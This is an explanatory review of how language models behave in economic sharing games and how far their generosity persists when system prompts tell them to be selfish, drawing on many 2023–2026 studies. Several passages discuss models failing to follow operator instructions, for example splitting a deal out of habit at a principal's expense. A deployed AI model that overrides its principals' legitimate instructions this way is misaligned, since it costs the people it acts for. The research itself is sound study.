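# Prosocial defaults in language models and their resistance to selfish instructions

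## The games, the instructions and the training stages involved

Businesses increasingly use large language models as agents that negotiate, trade or allocate money. Researchers have tested many of these models in the sharing games that economists use to study altruism in people. The models often split the money evenly or cooperate, which psychologists call prosocial behaviour because it benefits someone else at the giver's expense. Some models still share when they are told to be selfish, though they share less.

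Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, provide a simple case. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, that it was "a selfish decision maker" paired with another player. They then asked it to divide $100 by replying with one whole number, the amount for the other player. On average the model gave away $22.10. Without the word "selfish" it gave $46.40, and with "generous" in its place $49.10. (These are averages over the model's likeliest answers, weighted by their probability, so no single reply need have been 22.)

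The $22 could have several explanations. Training may have given the model some consideration for others that the instruction did not override. The model may also have been playing a selfish person, since selfish people sometimes don't take everything. Or it may have followed the instruction badly, as small models often do. The difference matters to anyone who deploys a model, because one that keeps sharing despite instructions could protect strangers from a ruthless business but could also lose an honest business money.

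### The games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely self-interested dictator would keep everything. Because the recipient can neither punish nor reward the dictator, *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) treats any gift as non-strategic, a sign of generosity, fairness or concern for the other person. The giving share is the percentage of the money that the dictator gives away.

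The usual human benchmark comes from Christoph Engel's meta-analysis, *Dictator games* (2011), which found that dictators gave away about 28% on average. Roughly 36% of them gave nothing, so those who gave at all must have given more than 40% on average. A model that always gives 28% would therefore match the human average but behave like few actual people. FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts, in its entry *Dictator games*, records a 2014 re-analysis by Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann that found Engel's results robust with one important exception. People give less when the rules also let dictators take money from the other player, an effect that Engel had not found to be significant.

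Four other games mix concern for others with strategy, which makes generous play harder to interpret.

The ultimatum game adds a veto for the responder to the dictator game. A proposer offers a split of, say, $100, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A purely self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expected one would offer the minimum. Human responders do reject low offers, and human proposers offer about 40% on average, perhaps partly from generosity and partly from fear of rejection.

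In the trust game, an investor with $100 chooses how much of it to send to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player returns as much of it as they like. A self-interested second player returns nothing, and an investor who expects this sends nothing. But the investor profits if more than a third of the tripled sum comes back, so a large investment can reflect either kindness or an expectation that the second player will return enough.

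In Zhang and colleagues' version of the public goods game, four players hold $20 each and may put any part of it into a common pot. Every player then receives half of the pot's contents, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor and $2 to the group as a whole. If all four contribute everything, each ends with $40, twice what they would have if nobody contributed. But a player who keeps the $20 while the other three contribute everything ends with $50, and the self-interested choice is to contribute nothing.

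The Prisoner's Dilemma reduces the same conflict to two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) uses typical payoffs: 3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so it is the self-interested move in a single round. Many experiments run for several rounds, however, and a player can then have a selfish reason to cooperate, because the partner may answer defection with defection. If both players know which round is the last, the self-interested choice in strict theory is still to defect in every round, but few people play that way.

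The dictator game is the clearest measure of how selfish a model can be, followed by the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Training, and who gives the instructions

A model first learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) calls a model with only this training a base model. Base models continue text and do not reliably follow instructions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model asked for the capital of France may well add a question about the capital of Italy, while a model with further training answers "Paris".

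Post-training covers all the training that comes after the base model. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from instructions paired with example answers. Learning from human feedback often follows. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how people rank alternative answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their rankings, and the developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes one shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Developers also use post-training to make models refuse dangerous requests. "Instruct" in the name of Meta's model marks it as a post-trained version.

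Generosity could enter during pretraining or post-training. The text a base model learns from contains a lot of human writing about fair shares, and the people who rank answers during post-training may prefer the considerate ones. A natural test is to compare a base model with its post-trained version in the same game, but this is awkward because a base model has not been trained to follow instructions. It processes "You are a selfish decision maker" as the opening line of a document and continues it the way such documents tend to continue.

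Once a model is in use, several parties tell it what to do, and the terms for them come largely from developers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It defines operators as the companies and individuals who build products on a model. An operator typically writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the model receives before a conversation starts and which the product's users may never see. A principal is anyone whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. Operators and users are principals, but the other side in a negotiation is not. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's comparable scheme for deciding which instructions apply, called the Chain of Command.

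Askell and colleagues use "default" for what a model does absent other instructions. In these games, that means what it does when its instructions don't say how selfish or generous to be. Operators may change many defaults, within limits. For example, Claude is not supposed to follow an operator's orders to deceive users in ways that damage their interests or to cause significant harm to third parties. None of these limits would stop a model from keeping all $100 in a dictator game. The limits are also statements of intent, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training may not always achieve what the document describes.

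### Three ways to ask for selfishness

A selfish instruction is any prompt that tells a model to care only or mainly about its own payoff. Experimenters word these instructions quite differently, and if a model keeps giving despite one, the meaning of that result depends on the wording.

The simplest way to tell a model to be selfish is with a trait word. Zhang and colleagues changed one adjective in the system prompt from "generous" to "selfish" and left the rest alone, so any difference in giving must come from that word. They also tried near-synonyms such as "egoistic". The weakness of a trait word is that it doesn't specify an amount. Ordinary people in the dictator role give 28% on average, so a model that gives 10% when told to be selfish has arguably followed the instruction.

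Other experimenters give the model a character to play. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, play a cunning strategist, a calculating politician or a "shrewd businessperson who excels at identifying opportunities for personal profit". They left the game's payoffs out of these descriptions so that the model would have to work out how such a person would behave. A shrewd businessperson might share with an investment partner to maintain the relationship. If the model gives while playing a character, that is therefore evidence of how it imagines the character, and only indirect evidence of any reluctance to be selfish. Likewise, a model that plays a miser convincingly has shown that it can portray selfishness, which need not mean that it tends to be selfish itself.

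The most direct selfish instruction states a goal. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos instruct their players to maximise their own cumulative payoff, and Phelps and Russell quote a similar line from the economist John Horton, "You only care about your own payoff". Such instructions leave little to interpret. In a dictator game, the goal implies giving nothing, so a model that gives anything has either failed to follow the instruction or failed to see what it implies.

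Real prompts often mix these forms. Phelps and Russell's dictator-game prompt states that the object is to earn money for yourself, even when the character is a selfless philanthropist. The same line appears for every character, so even their supposedly neutral control condition contained a mild selfish goal.

Residual giving is the giving share that remains under a selfish instruction. By the reasoning above, residual giving of 20% would be much more surprising when the instruction states a goal than when it uses a trait word.

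### Whose money it is

Phelps and Russell point out that experimental economists pay their human subjects real money that depends on how they play. A human dictator who gives away $28 takes home $28 less, but a language model loses nothing by giving because the $100 exists only as text in a prompt. The recipient is usually imaginary as well. Phelps and Russell's prompts describe a partner waiting in the next room, but both the partner and the room were invented.

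A model's "own" payoff is hypothetical, so it gives up nothing by being generous. Einwiller and colleagues list "absence of self-interest or goals" among the possible explanations for the even splits they observed, along with biases from training and a tendency to treat fairness as the safe answer. If a model has no use for money, an even split may only be its prediction of what a good answer looks like. Keeping everything also takes nothing from the imaginary recipient, so a model that does this in a game has not shown that it would take money from an actual person.

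When a model acts for a principal, such as a small firm buying a van, it handles real money that belongs to someone else. If it splits the difference with the seller out of habit, it is being generous at the firm's expense. Most people would call that a fault in a human agent, and few would call a human agent selfish for driving a hard bargain. Askell and colleagues similarly ask Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It would be troubling if such an agent lied to the seller or cheated a customer, but a dictator game offers no opportunity for either.

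How generous a model is in a laboratory game, how willing it is to play a selfish character, and how it treats others while earning money for a principal are therefore separate things to measure. They may be correlated, but showing that would take evidence.

### Three claims and what would count against them

The weakest claim is that models are prosocial by default, meaning that with no instruction about selfishness, they give or cooperate more than a purely self-interested player would. Models that kept the whole sum or defected in single-round games would count against this claim. There is some evidence of this kind, as *CoopEval* (2026) reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas. Generosity that came and went with trivial changes of wording would also count against the claim, because a default that depends on how the options are labelled is not much of a disposition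 to share.

A stronger claim is that the default partly survives selfish instructions. The $22 is evidence for this, but it comes only from a trait-word instruction. The clearest evidence against the claim would be models that give nothing when a prompt gives them the goal of maximising their own payoff. Any remaining giving would also lose most of its significance if it occurred mainly in models that follow other instructions poorly, or if it disappeared when models could reason before answering. A separate question is whether a model is easier to push towards generosity than away from it. This is hard to measure because a model that already gives 46% can give only slightly more before it passes an even split.

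The strongest claim is that post-training sets a floor, meaning a level of consideration for others below which no operator instruction can push a given model. This claim has two parts, that a floor exists and that post-training put it there. A single system prompt that brought a model's giving to zero would refute a floor on giving for that model, but failed attempts can't prove there is one, because a better prompt might succeed. The $22 is only the amount one small model still gave when prompted with one adjective, so it does not establish a floor. If a base model resisted selfish prompts as much as its post-trained version did, the resistance would come from the text it was trained on, not from post-training.

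A model could also have a floor on conduct without having one on giving in games. It might keep every dollar of an imaginary $100 when an operator tells it to, and still refuse to defraud a customer. The dictator game would not measure the floor on conduct, which matters more, so evidence about conduct has to come from agents that deal with other parties on a principal's behalf.

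## How much models give when nobody tells them how to behave

Residual giving, the amount a model still gives under a selfish instruction, means little without a default to compare it with. The small Llama model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave 46% by default and 22% when they called it selfish, so one word cut its giving by about half. If it had given 22% by default, the word would have had no effect. An instruction also can't reduce the giving of a model that keeps everything by default. Defaults range from giving nothing to giving more than half.

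### Even splits and what disturbs them

Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models from eight developers, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini. Most were the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and all are old by late-2026 standards. Each model had to divide a sum, normally $10, between itself and another participant. Models can react to trivial differences in wording, so the researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the request and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per setting. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, with eight versions of each. The units included several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice.

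Most of the models typically split the money evenly, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit, whereas people give away 28% on average. When the models didn't split it evenly, they usually gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, which favoured itself more often than the others did.

DeepSeek V3 and Claude barely moved from an even split when the researchers reworded the request or changed the amount or unit. Gemini was much less stable. It gave a larger share as the amounts grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. It was also far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", which is hard to explain by any attitude towards other people.

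Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. Einwiller and colleagues also tested the long system prompts of four commercial chat products on all eight models. DeepSeek's prompt made four models clearly more generous, including DeepSeek itself, and Grok's had a similar effect on three. Claude's had little effect on any model. An operator can therefore change how generous a model is without intending to.

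The wording of the request may also have encouraged sharing. One version told the model to "decide how to distribute" the money between itself and a participant, which suggests that both should get some.

### Models that keep most of the money

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran the dictator game on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. In their version, if the recipient rejects the offer, the dictator keeps the whole pot, so a rejection never hurts the dictator. They collected about 120 answers from each model, varying the size of the pot, whether the model had to explain itself, and whether the prompt addressed it as a player or an adviser.

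They also checked comprehension with what they call the pie game. The second player chooses which of the two portions to take, so an even split is the self-interested choice for the first player. Every model they report on divided the pot roughly in half. Google's Gemma 3 offered about 49% in the pie game and nothing in the dictator game, so a failure to notice the rules does not explain its zero offer.

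The wording closest to an ordinary dictator game addresses the model directly as the player. With that wording, Cook and colleagues' regression estimates of giving are spread quite evenly between 0% and 54%. The average over the ten models is about 33%, not far above the human figure. Cook and colleagues conclude that most models favour something close to an even split, with Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as the exceptions. That seems a little too simple given the spread, and Mistral Small 3.1 gave about 16%, less than Maverick's 20%.

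Some of this giving may also rest on a mistake. Microsoft's Phi 4 had to justify an offer of 40%, and its stated reason was that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. That reason makes sense in the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing, but it is irrelevant here because the rules contain no such penalty. The stated reason may not be what produced the offer, but if Phi 4 gave to avoid a rejection, its gifts are weaker evidence of concern for the other player.

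Two economics papers from early 2026, with no authors or data in common, add larger commercial models and the ultimatum game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, queried ten models 300 times at each of five stakes, from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees. They borrowed their instructions from an experiment in Northeast India whose designers wanted to elicit low offers. The prompt tells the model to respond as if it were human and states that a proposer who wants to earn as much as possible should offer the minimum. The results therefore don't show a neutral default, because the prompt nudges models towards selfishness while its request to act like a person pulls in a different direction.

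The table groups models from both dictator-game experiments by the average share they gave. The figures for Polachek and colleagues are simple averages over the five stakes.

| Average giving share | Cook and colleagues, model addressed as the player | Polachek and colleagues, model told that the minimum pays most |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | Phi 4 (54%), OLMo 2 (51%), Mistral v0.3 (49%), Llama 4 Scout (46%) | GPT-4 (49%), GPT-4o (46%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (41%) |
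| 21–39% | Phi 4 Reasoning (36%), Phi 4 Reasoning Plus (34%), Mistral Small 3.2 (29%) | Kimi K1.5 (35%), GPT-5.1 (34%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (22%) |
| 1–20% | Llama 4 Maverick (20%), Mistral Small 3.1 (16%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (15%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (7%), Claude Opus 4.1 (3%) |
| Nothing or almost nothing | Gemma 3 | DeepSeek-R1 |

(Two labels in the last column are doubtful. The identifier that Polachek and colleagues list for "Opus 4.1" belongs to Opus 4.5, and the one for "GPT-5.1" belongs to GPT-5.)

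The averages obscure some odd differences between stakes. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, but exactly a fifth of 2,000 rupees, in all 300 runs at each of those stakes. GPT-5.1 gave 46% of the smallest stake, 13% of the middle one and 47% of the largest. Each figure is based on hundreds of answers, so chance can't explain these swings. Neither model seems to apply a consistent standard for how much others deserve.

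### Offers that the other side can refuse

A self-interested player should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, since only the ultimatum responder can reject the offer. Half of the models that Polachek and colleagues tested offered less in the ultimatum game. GPT-4, for example, gave 49% as a dictator but offered only 23% in the ultimatum game. The researchers attribute this to weak strategic reasoning. Their prompts may be partly responsible, because the ultimatum version includes a longer argument that a rational responder would accept any offer.

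Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, used simpler and more neutral prompts for the ultimatum game. They tested six models with pots from $10 to $10,000, against either a human or another AI. Each model either played for itself or advised a person. Average offers ranged from 7.5% of the pot for GPT-5 mini to 68% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Gemma 3 offered 23%, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 33%, Llama 3.3 70B 44% and Mistral 7B 62%. Human proposers offer slightly more than 40%.

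Fear of rejection could justify offering up to half, but it is a poor reason to offer two-thirds. Araujo and Uhlig call this an "altruistic mode", although the models often cited caution in their explanations. Mistral advised one user to keep $1 and hand over $9 to maximize the chance of acceptance. By their own standards, the models also overestimated how much it takes to satisfy a responder, since all six would on average accept less as responders than they offered as proposers. GPT-5 mini would accept 0.2%, and Llama 3.2 3B would accept 36%.

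In one case, the role mattered even more than the model. Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of a $10 pot when playing for itself, but recommended offering only about 20% when advising a person. The same model can therefore look very generous or fairly tough, depending on whose money it is supposed to be. For a business, the 20% figure is the relevant one, and it is much less alarming.

### A threshold for giving

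Cook and colleagues also tried to measure how strongly each model's choices lean towards equality. They adapted a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which assigns a value to each possible offer:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

Here p is the share the dictator offers, and 1 − p is the share the dictator keeps. The second term subtracts a penalty, scaled by α, when the dictator ends up with more than the recipient. The third term subtracts a penalty, scaled by β, when the dictator ends up with less.

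For any offer below half, the formula simplifies to (1 − α) + (2α − 1)p. Handing over one more dollar costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap between the players by two dollars, which is worth 2α. If α is above 1/2, each extra dollar is therefore worth giving, and the dictator carries on until the split is even. If α is below 1/2, not even the first dollar is worth giving, and the dictator keeps everything. At exactly 1/2 the dictator is indifferent between all offers up to an even split. Beyond half, each further dollar costs money and also widens the gap, so the dictator stops there. (The formula consequently can't account for models that give away most of the pot.)

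Cook and colleagues report their estimates as natural logarithms. Their human benchmark is ln α = −0.86, which makes α about 0.42. For Mistral Small 3.2 they estimate ln α = 0.84, or an α of about 2.3. With $100 to divide, the two compare as follows:

| | Value of keeping all $100 | Value of an even split | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.42 (human benchmark) | 100 − 42 = 58 | 50 | Keep everything |
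| α = 2.3 (Mistral Small 3.2) | 100 − 230 = −130 | 50 | Split evenly |

Most of the other estimates lie between about 1.5 and 3.7, well above the threshold. Maverick's is about 0.17. Gemma 3 has no estimate because it answered zero every time.

The human benchmark of 0.42 is too high. Cook and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of human experiments by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, which pools 289 estimates from 40 articles. An earlier version put people's average dislike of having less than others at 0.426 and their dislike of having more at 0.290. The 0.42 matches the first figure, but α in the formula above measures the second. The human figure should therefore be about 0.29, or 0.33 in the later version. Both are still below 1/2, and the correction widens the gap between people and most of the models.

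The formula predicts that an average person, with an α of 0.3, will give nothing, yet people give 28% on average. This is partly because the average combines people with a high α, who give half, and people with a low α, who give nothing. Real people also give intermediate amounts, which the formula doesn't predict unless one adds random noise to their choices, as Cook and colleagues do.

Because of this threshold, a model that still splits the money evenly when told to be selfish may have become much more selfish, as measured by α. Suppose an instruction halved Mistral Small 3.2's α, from 2.3 to about 1.2. Keeping all $100 would then be worth −16 and an even split would still be worth 50, so the model's best choice would not change. It would change only if the instruction removed more than three-quarters of the original α, and the model's giving would then drop from half to nothing at once.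 A model that still splits evenly could therefore stop giving altogether under a slightly stronger instruction.

In practice the change would be more gradual. With the amount of noise that Cook and colleagues estimate for this model, halving α would lower the average gift from about 49% to 39%, though an even split would still be the most likely answer. The α of 2.3 is also only a rough summary. A player with that value should nearly always give about half, but Mistral Small 3.2 gave 29% when the prompt addressed it as the player.

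Some evidence suggests that models do jump between giving nothing and giving half. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a task in which models could share 30 cents with a person whose conduct differed between two conditions. Claude gave exactly 15 cents every time in one condition and nothing every time in the other. Across all the models tested, only one answer fell between these amounts, a gift of 10 cents from GPT-4o. Human participants' gifts were spread between 0 and 30 cents. The formula would predict the models' jump if the recipient's conduct moved α across the threshold, but a habit of choosing obvious numbers would also produce it.

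### Newer models and other games

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested nine commercial models, some released as recently as July 2026. It showed each model the rules of the dictator game, asked for its move, and measured how far its answers were from those of human players on a scale from 0 to 100. All nine models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 25.8. Nine models would be very unlikely to agree to the decimal unless nearly all of them gave the same fixed answer every time.

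Given the earlier results, that answer was probably an even split, but the score alone doesn't prove it. If people gave about 25% on average and rarely more than half, a model that always gave half would be about as far from them as one that always gave nothing.

Even when a model always answers one prompt the same way, that answer may be a poor guide to how it answers another. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) tested many versions of seven economic tasks, including the dictator game, changing the presentation but not the payoffs. It fitted a simple model of each language model's behaviour on some versions and used it to predict behaviour on another. These predictions were often less accurate than those of a model fitted directly to the new version. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, was more consistent than the other language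 models. Even for the more stable models, a default giving share is therefore measured under a particular wording.

The models differ more in games that involve more than dividing a sum. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), each member of a group decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute, with no communication and nobody in charge. Claude cooperated in 100% of cases, GPT-4o in 99.7% and Gemini in 96%, against 64% for DeepSeek, 16% for Grok and 0% for Qwen. Claude's 100% cooperation rate still meant an average contribution of only 10 tokens. Half is a strange amount to give in this game, since it is neither the selfish choice nor the fully cooperative one. It looks more like an even split carried over from simpler games than an attempt to help the group.

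Many models also cooperate more persistently than people in a repeated public goods game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares eleven models with human players and finds that eight started with contributions close to the human level. People usually contribute less as the rounds go by, but seven of the models ended up contributing more than they had at first, and only one contributed less.

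Other recent models show little sign of this. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to take or pass. At most of the decision points, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took almost every time, much as game theory recommends. This fits CoopEval's finding that recent models defect in single-round dilemmas.

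Many models are therefore prosocial by default, but not all. The pattern is strongest in the dictator game, where a large share of models give more than the average person and an even split is the most common behavior. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 are exceptions even there, though DeepSeek-R1 had been told that the minimum offer pays most. In social dilemmas, defaults vary too much between models for a common one to be meaningful. Testing whether generosity survives a selfish instruction therefore requires measuring how much the same model gives under the same wording without that instruction, and we can't learn much from a model that gives almost nothing to begin with.

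## What remains when a model is told to be selfish

Researchers have given language models selfish instructions since at least 2023, when the economist John Horton had OpenAI's GPT-3 replay dictator games from a 2002 human experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In these games, the dictator picks between two fixed outcomes instead of naming an amount. For example, "Left" pays the dictator 600 and the other player 400, while "Right" pays the dictator 300 and the other player 700. Horton's selfish instruction was "You only care about your own payoff". According to Phelps and Russell's summary, the newer versions of GPT-3 tended to follow it, but it made no difference to the older ones.

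Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, have since repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model. Each model played each game 100 times. When the prompt stated no preference, Llama leaned towards the selfish options and the other three towards the options with the larger total payoff. When the prompt included Horton's sentence, all four took the option that paid them more almost every time.

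That leaves very little residual giving, but the test is coarse. The model only compares two numbers and can't give away a small amount. A model that would give away $5 out of $100 if it could name any amount would probably still take 600 over 300 and look perfectly selfish.

In a study first posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, Phelps and Russell assigned GPT-3.5 a character to play instead of a goal. They wrote three characters for each of five groups: altruistic, cooperative, competitive, selfish and a control group with prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each character came in 30 versions that differed in details like capital letters and the partner's pronoun, which made 450 simulated participants. Across two games, three versions of GPT-3.5 and two settings for randomness, they produced 32,400 observations.

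In the dictator game, the control group gave 18% on average and the selfish characters gave 5%. The competitive characters, such as a "ruthless equities trader", gave 3%, while the cooperative and altruistic ones gave 38% and 44%. The groups ranked in the same order in a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the selfish characters cooperated 41% of the time and the control group 56%.

The results convincingly supported only three of the researchers' ten hypotheses. Altruistic and cooperative characters cooperated more than selfish and competitive ones, all groups cooperated more in the repeated game, and the kinder characters adjusted to how their partner behaved. Most of the more specific predictions failed, including the prediction that selfish characters would cooperate as little as possible whatever their partner did. GPT-3.5 evidently distinguished selfish roles from kind ones, but its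 choices didn't follow a precise definition of selfishness.

### Dictator and trust games

Llama 3.1 8B kept much more of its generosity, giving 22% when told to be a selfish decision maker, compared with 46% by default. Zhang and colleagues tested the difference between their selfish and generous prompts with eight variations. They changed the pot to $20, $70 or $128, replaced "selfish" with "egoistic" and "generous" with "prosocial", and reworded the request in terms of allocating or receiving money. The selfish version produced less giving than the generous version every time, so the effect doesn't depend on one choice of adjective or on a $100 pot.

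Some of the difference from GPT-3.5 may come from the line about earning money in Phelps and Russell's prompts. Zhang and colleagues stated no goal, so any effect of their prompts had to come from a single adjective.

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, used the trust game, in which the sender makes a strategic decision and the receiver makes a non-strategic one in the same round. In their version, both players start with 12 points, and the sender can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them. The amount sent is then tripled, as is standard in the game.

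The researchers typed their prompts into three public chatbots, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini), in late 2023 and early 2024. Each chatbot played first without a persona and then as "individuals with selfish or unselfish behaviors". The human data come from an earlier experiment with 82 women. The "selfish" humans are the roughly 30% who had given away less than a tenth of their money in a separate dictator game.

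| One-round trust game | Sent by default | Sent when selfish | Returned by default | Returned when selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | about 50% | 23% | about 32% | 7% |
| Bard | about 50% | 49% | about 27% | 17% |
| Claude | about 50% | 20% | about 23% | 0% |
| Humans | about 50% | about 49% | 17% | 18% |

As receivers, all three chatbots responded to the selfish persona, and Claude followed it completely. Surprisingly, human participants who had kept nearly everything as dictators sent and returned about as much as everyone else, so selfishness in one game poorly predicted selfishness in another.

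The senders' behavior is harder to explain. Bard sent as much as before, and the other two still sent a fifth or more of their points. If the aim was to make a profit, they overestimated how much the receiver would return. A sender who sends 4 points leaves the receiver with 24 and needs 17% of those back to break even, and a sender who sends all 12 needs 25% of the receiver's 48. Each chatbot played both roles, and the selfish ChatGPT-4 and Claude receivers returned only 7% and 0%. On average, a selfish sender facing such a receiver would have ended with more points by sending nothing.

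These figures also varied between versions of the game. The selfish Claude sent 20% in the one-round game, 66% at the start of a six-round game, and 18% when a die roll could end the six-round game early. The format of the experiment may have contributed, because the chatbots wrote out 30 one-round games in a single reply. A model that has to produce 30 results at once may vary the moves to make them look plausible, which alone would make some selfish players generous.

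### Bargaining under a selfish persona

*When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) used an ultimatum game that let the proposer choose between only two ways to divide €40, either €20 each or €32 for the proposer and €8 for the responder. Its five personas are based on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how far people pursue their own interests at others' expense. The mildest persona puts fairness and cooperation ahead of personal gain. The harshest begins "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests, often at the expense of others" and adds that the character may enjoy other people's suffering, which goes beyond ordinary selfishness.

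Across 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, even splits fell from 91% of proposals under the mildest persona to 17% under the harshest. Ferraz and colleagues compare this with more than 2,000 human proposers who had taken a questionnaire on the same trait. Among them, even splits fell from 90% for the lowest scorers to 34% for the highest. The harshest persona therefore made the models more selfish than the most selfish group of people. The models' average giving fell only from about 47% of the money to 25%, but the least generous option still gave away 20%, so most of that 25% was compulsory.

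The 17% is an average over models that behaved very differently. Under the two harshest personas, 12 of the 17 models chose the selfish split more than 99% of the time. The other five must therefore have offered an even split in more than half of their games under the harshest persona. One of them, a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters, offered an even split in 94% of its games across all five personas, so it must have done so in at least 69% of its games under the ruthless persona. Such a small model seems more likely to have followed the persona poorly than to have been unusually considerate.

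Ferraz and colleagues also ran a smaller test on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Both always offered an even split under the two mildest personas and never did under the other three. The middle persona starts with "You balance self-interest and the interests of others", so a few even splits would have fit it, and both models were more selfish than it required.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan et al., 2025) reports what looks like the opposite result. Pairs of models bargained over $10 for up to five rounds, and neither player got anything if they never agreed. Each player's system prompt made it greedy, fair or selfless. Across 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, greedy proposers ended up with 60–64% of the pot on average. The researchers had expected at least 70%, a threshold they derived loosely from studies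 of human bargaining.

The greedy proposers rarely stepped out of their role. They labelled their opening offer as greedy or very greedy in 896 of 899 games, but the offers themselves were often moderate. (The original paper also claimed that greedy proposers came closer to the greedy norm when they departed from greedy strategies. An October 2026 correction withdrew this claim, which came from an error in the analysis code.)

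Selfless proposers also fell short of their norm, which was to keep no more than 30%. Their opening offers missed that target by 58 cents more than fair proposers' offers missed an even split. The corresponding figure for greedy proposers was 62 cents. If concern for the other player were holding the greedy proposers back, it should have pushed the selfless ones to their target. A general pull towards moderate offers would explain both shortfalls.

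Yadav and colleagues added a small test of newer models, with ten games per condition. When both players were greedy, GPT-5.2 proposers got only 47–48% of the pot, about what a fair player would get. Claude Opus 4.8 proposers got exactly half against fair or greedy responders and 89–90% against selfless ones.

The Claude result is probably the most informative one in the study. The greedy instruction stayed the same, and only the responder's persona differed. In the main experiment, the responder's persona had no significant effect on opening offers, which makes sense because the responder hadn't done anything yet. If that also holds for Claude, the even splits came from bargaining, with fair and greedy responders holding out for half and selfless ones accepting a tenth. Either way, Claude took nearly everything from the player least inclined to object, which is the opposite of how it would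 act if it cared about that player.

### What the remaining generosity could be

Selfish instructions usually lower giving substantially. The main exception is Bard as a sender. The giving that remains doesn't seem to have the same explanation in every game.

Strategic caution explains much of the remaining cooperation when the other side can respond. The clearest comparison comes from Phelps and Russell, who used the same selfish characters in two games. These characters gave 72% less than the control group in the dictator game, where the partner can do nothing, but cooperated only 27% less in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a partner may retaliate. Phelps and Russell had expected selfish characters to cooperate at times to win a partner's trust and then exploit it.

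In one version of GPT-3.5, selfish characters cooperated more with a partner who started by cooperating and then copied their moves than with one who always cooperated. A calculating player would do the same, since it gains nothing by being kind to someone who will cooperate anyway. However, the latest of the three versions didn't adjust significantly to its partner, so strategic calculation can't fully explain the selfish characters' cooperation, even in GPT-3.5.

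When told to be selfish, Llama 3.1 8B still gave away $22 in the dictator game, where caution is no reason to give because the recipient can't reject the offer. With neutral prompts, it gave away 46% in the dictator game but invested only 16% in the trust game. Its giving doesn't appear to be very strategic, since a player hoping for a return would give more in the trust game, where some of the money may come back.

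A mild reading of "selfish" may better explain Llama's $22. Selfish people still tip waiters and split bills, and the selfish humans in Ou and colleagues' comparison returned 18% to a stranger when they could have returned nothing.

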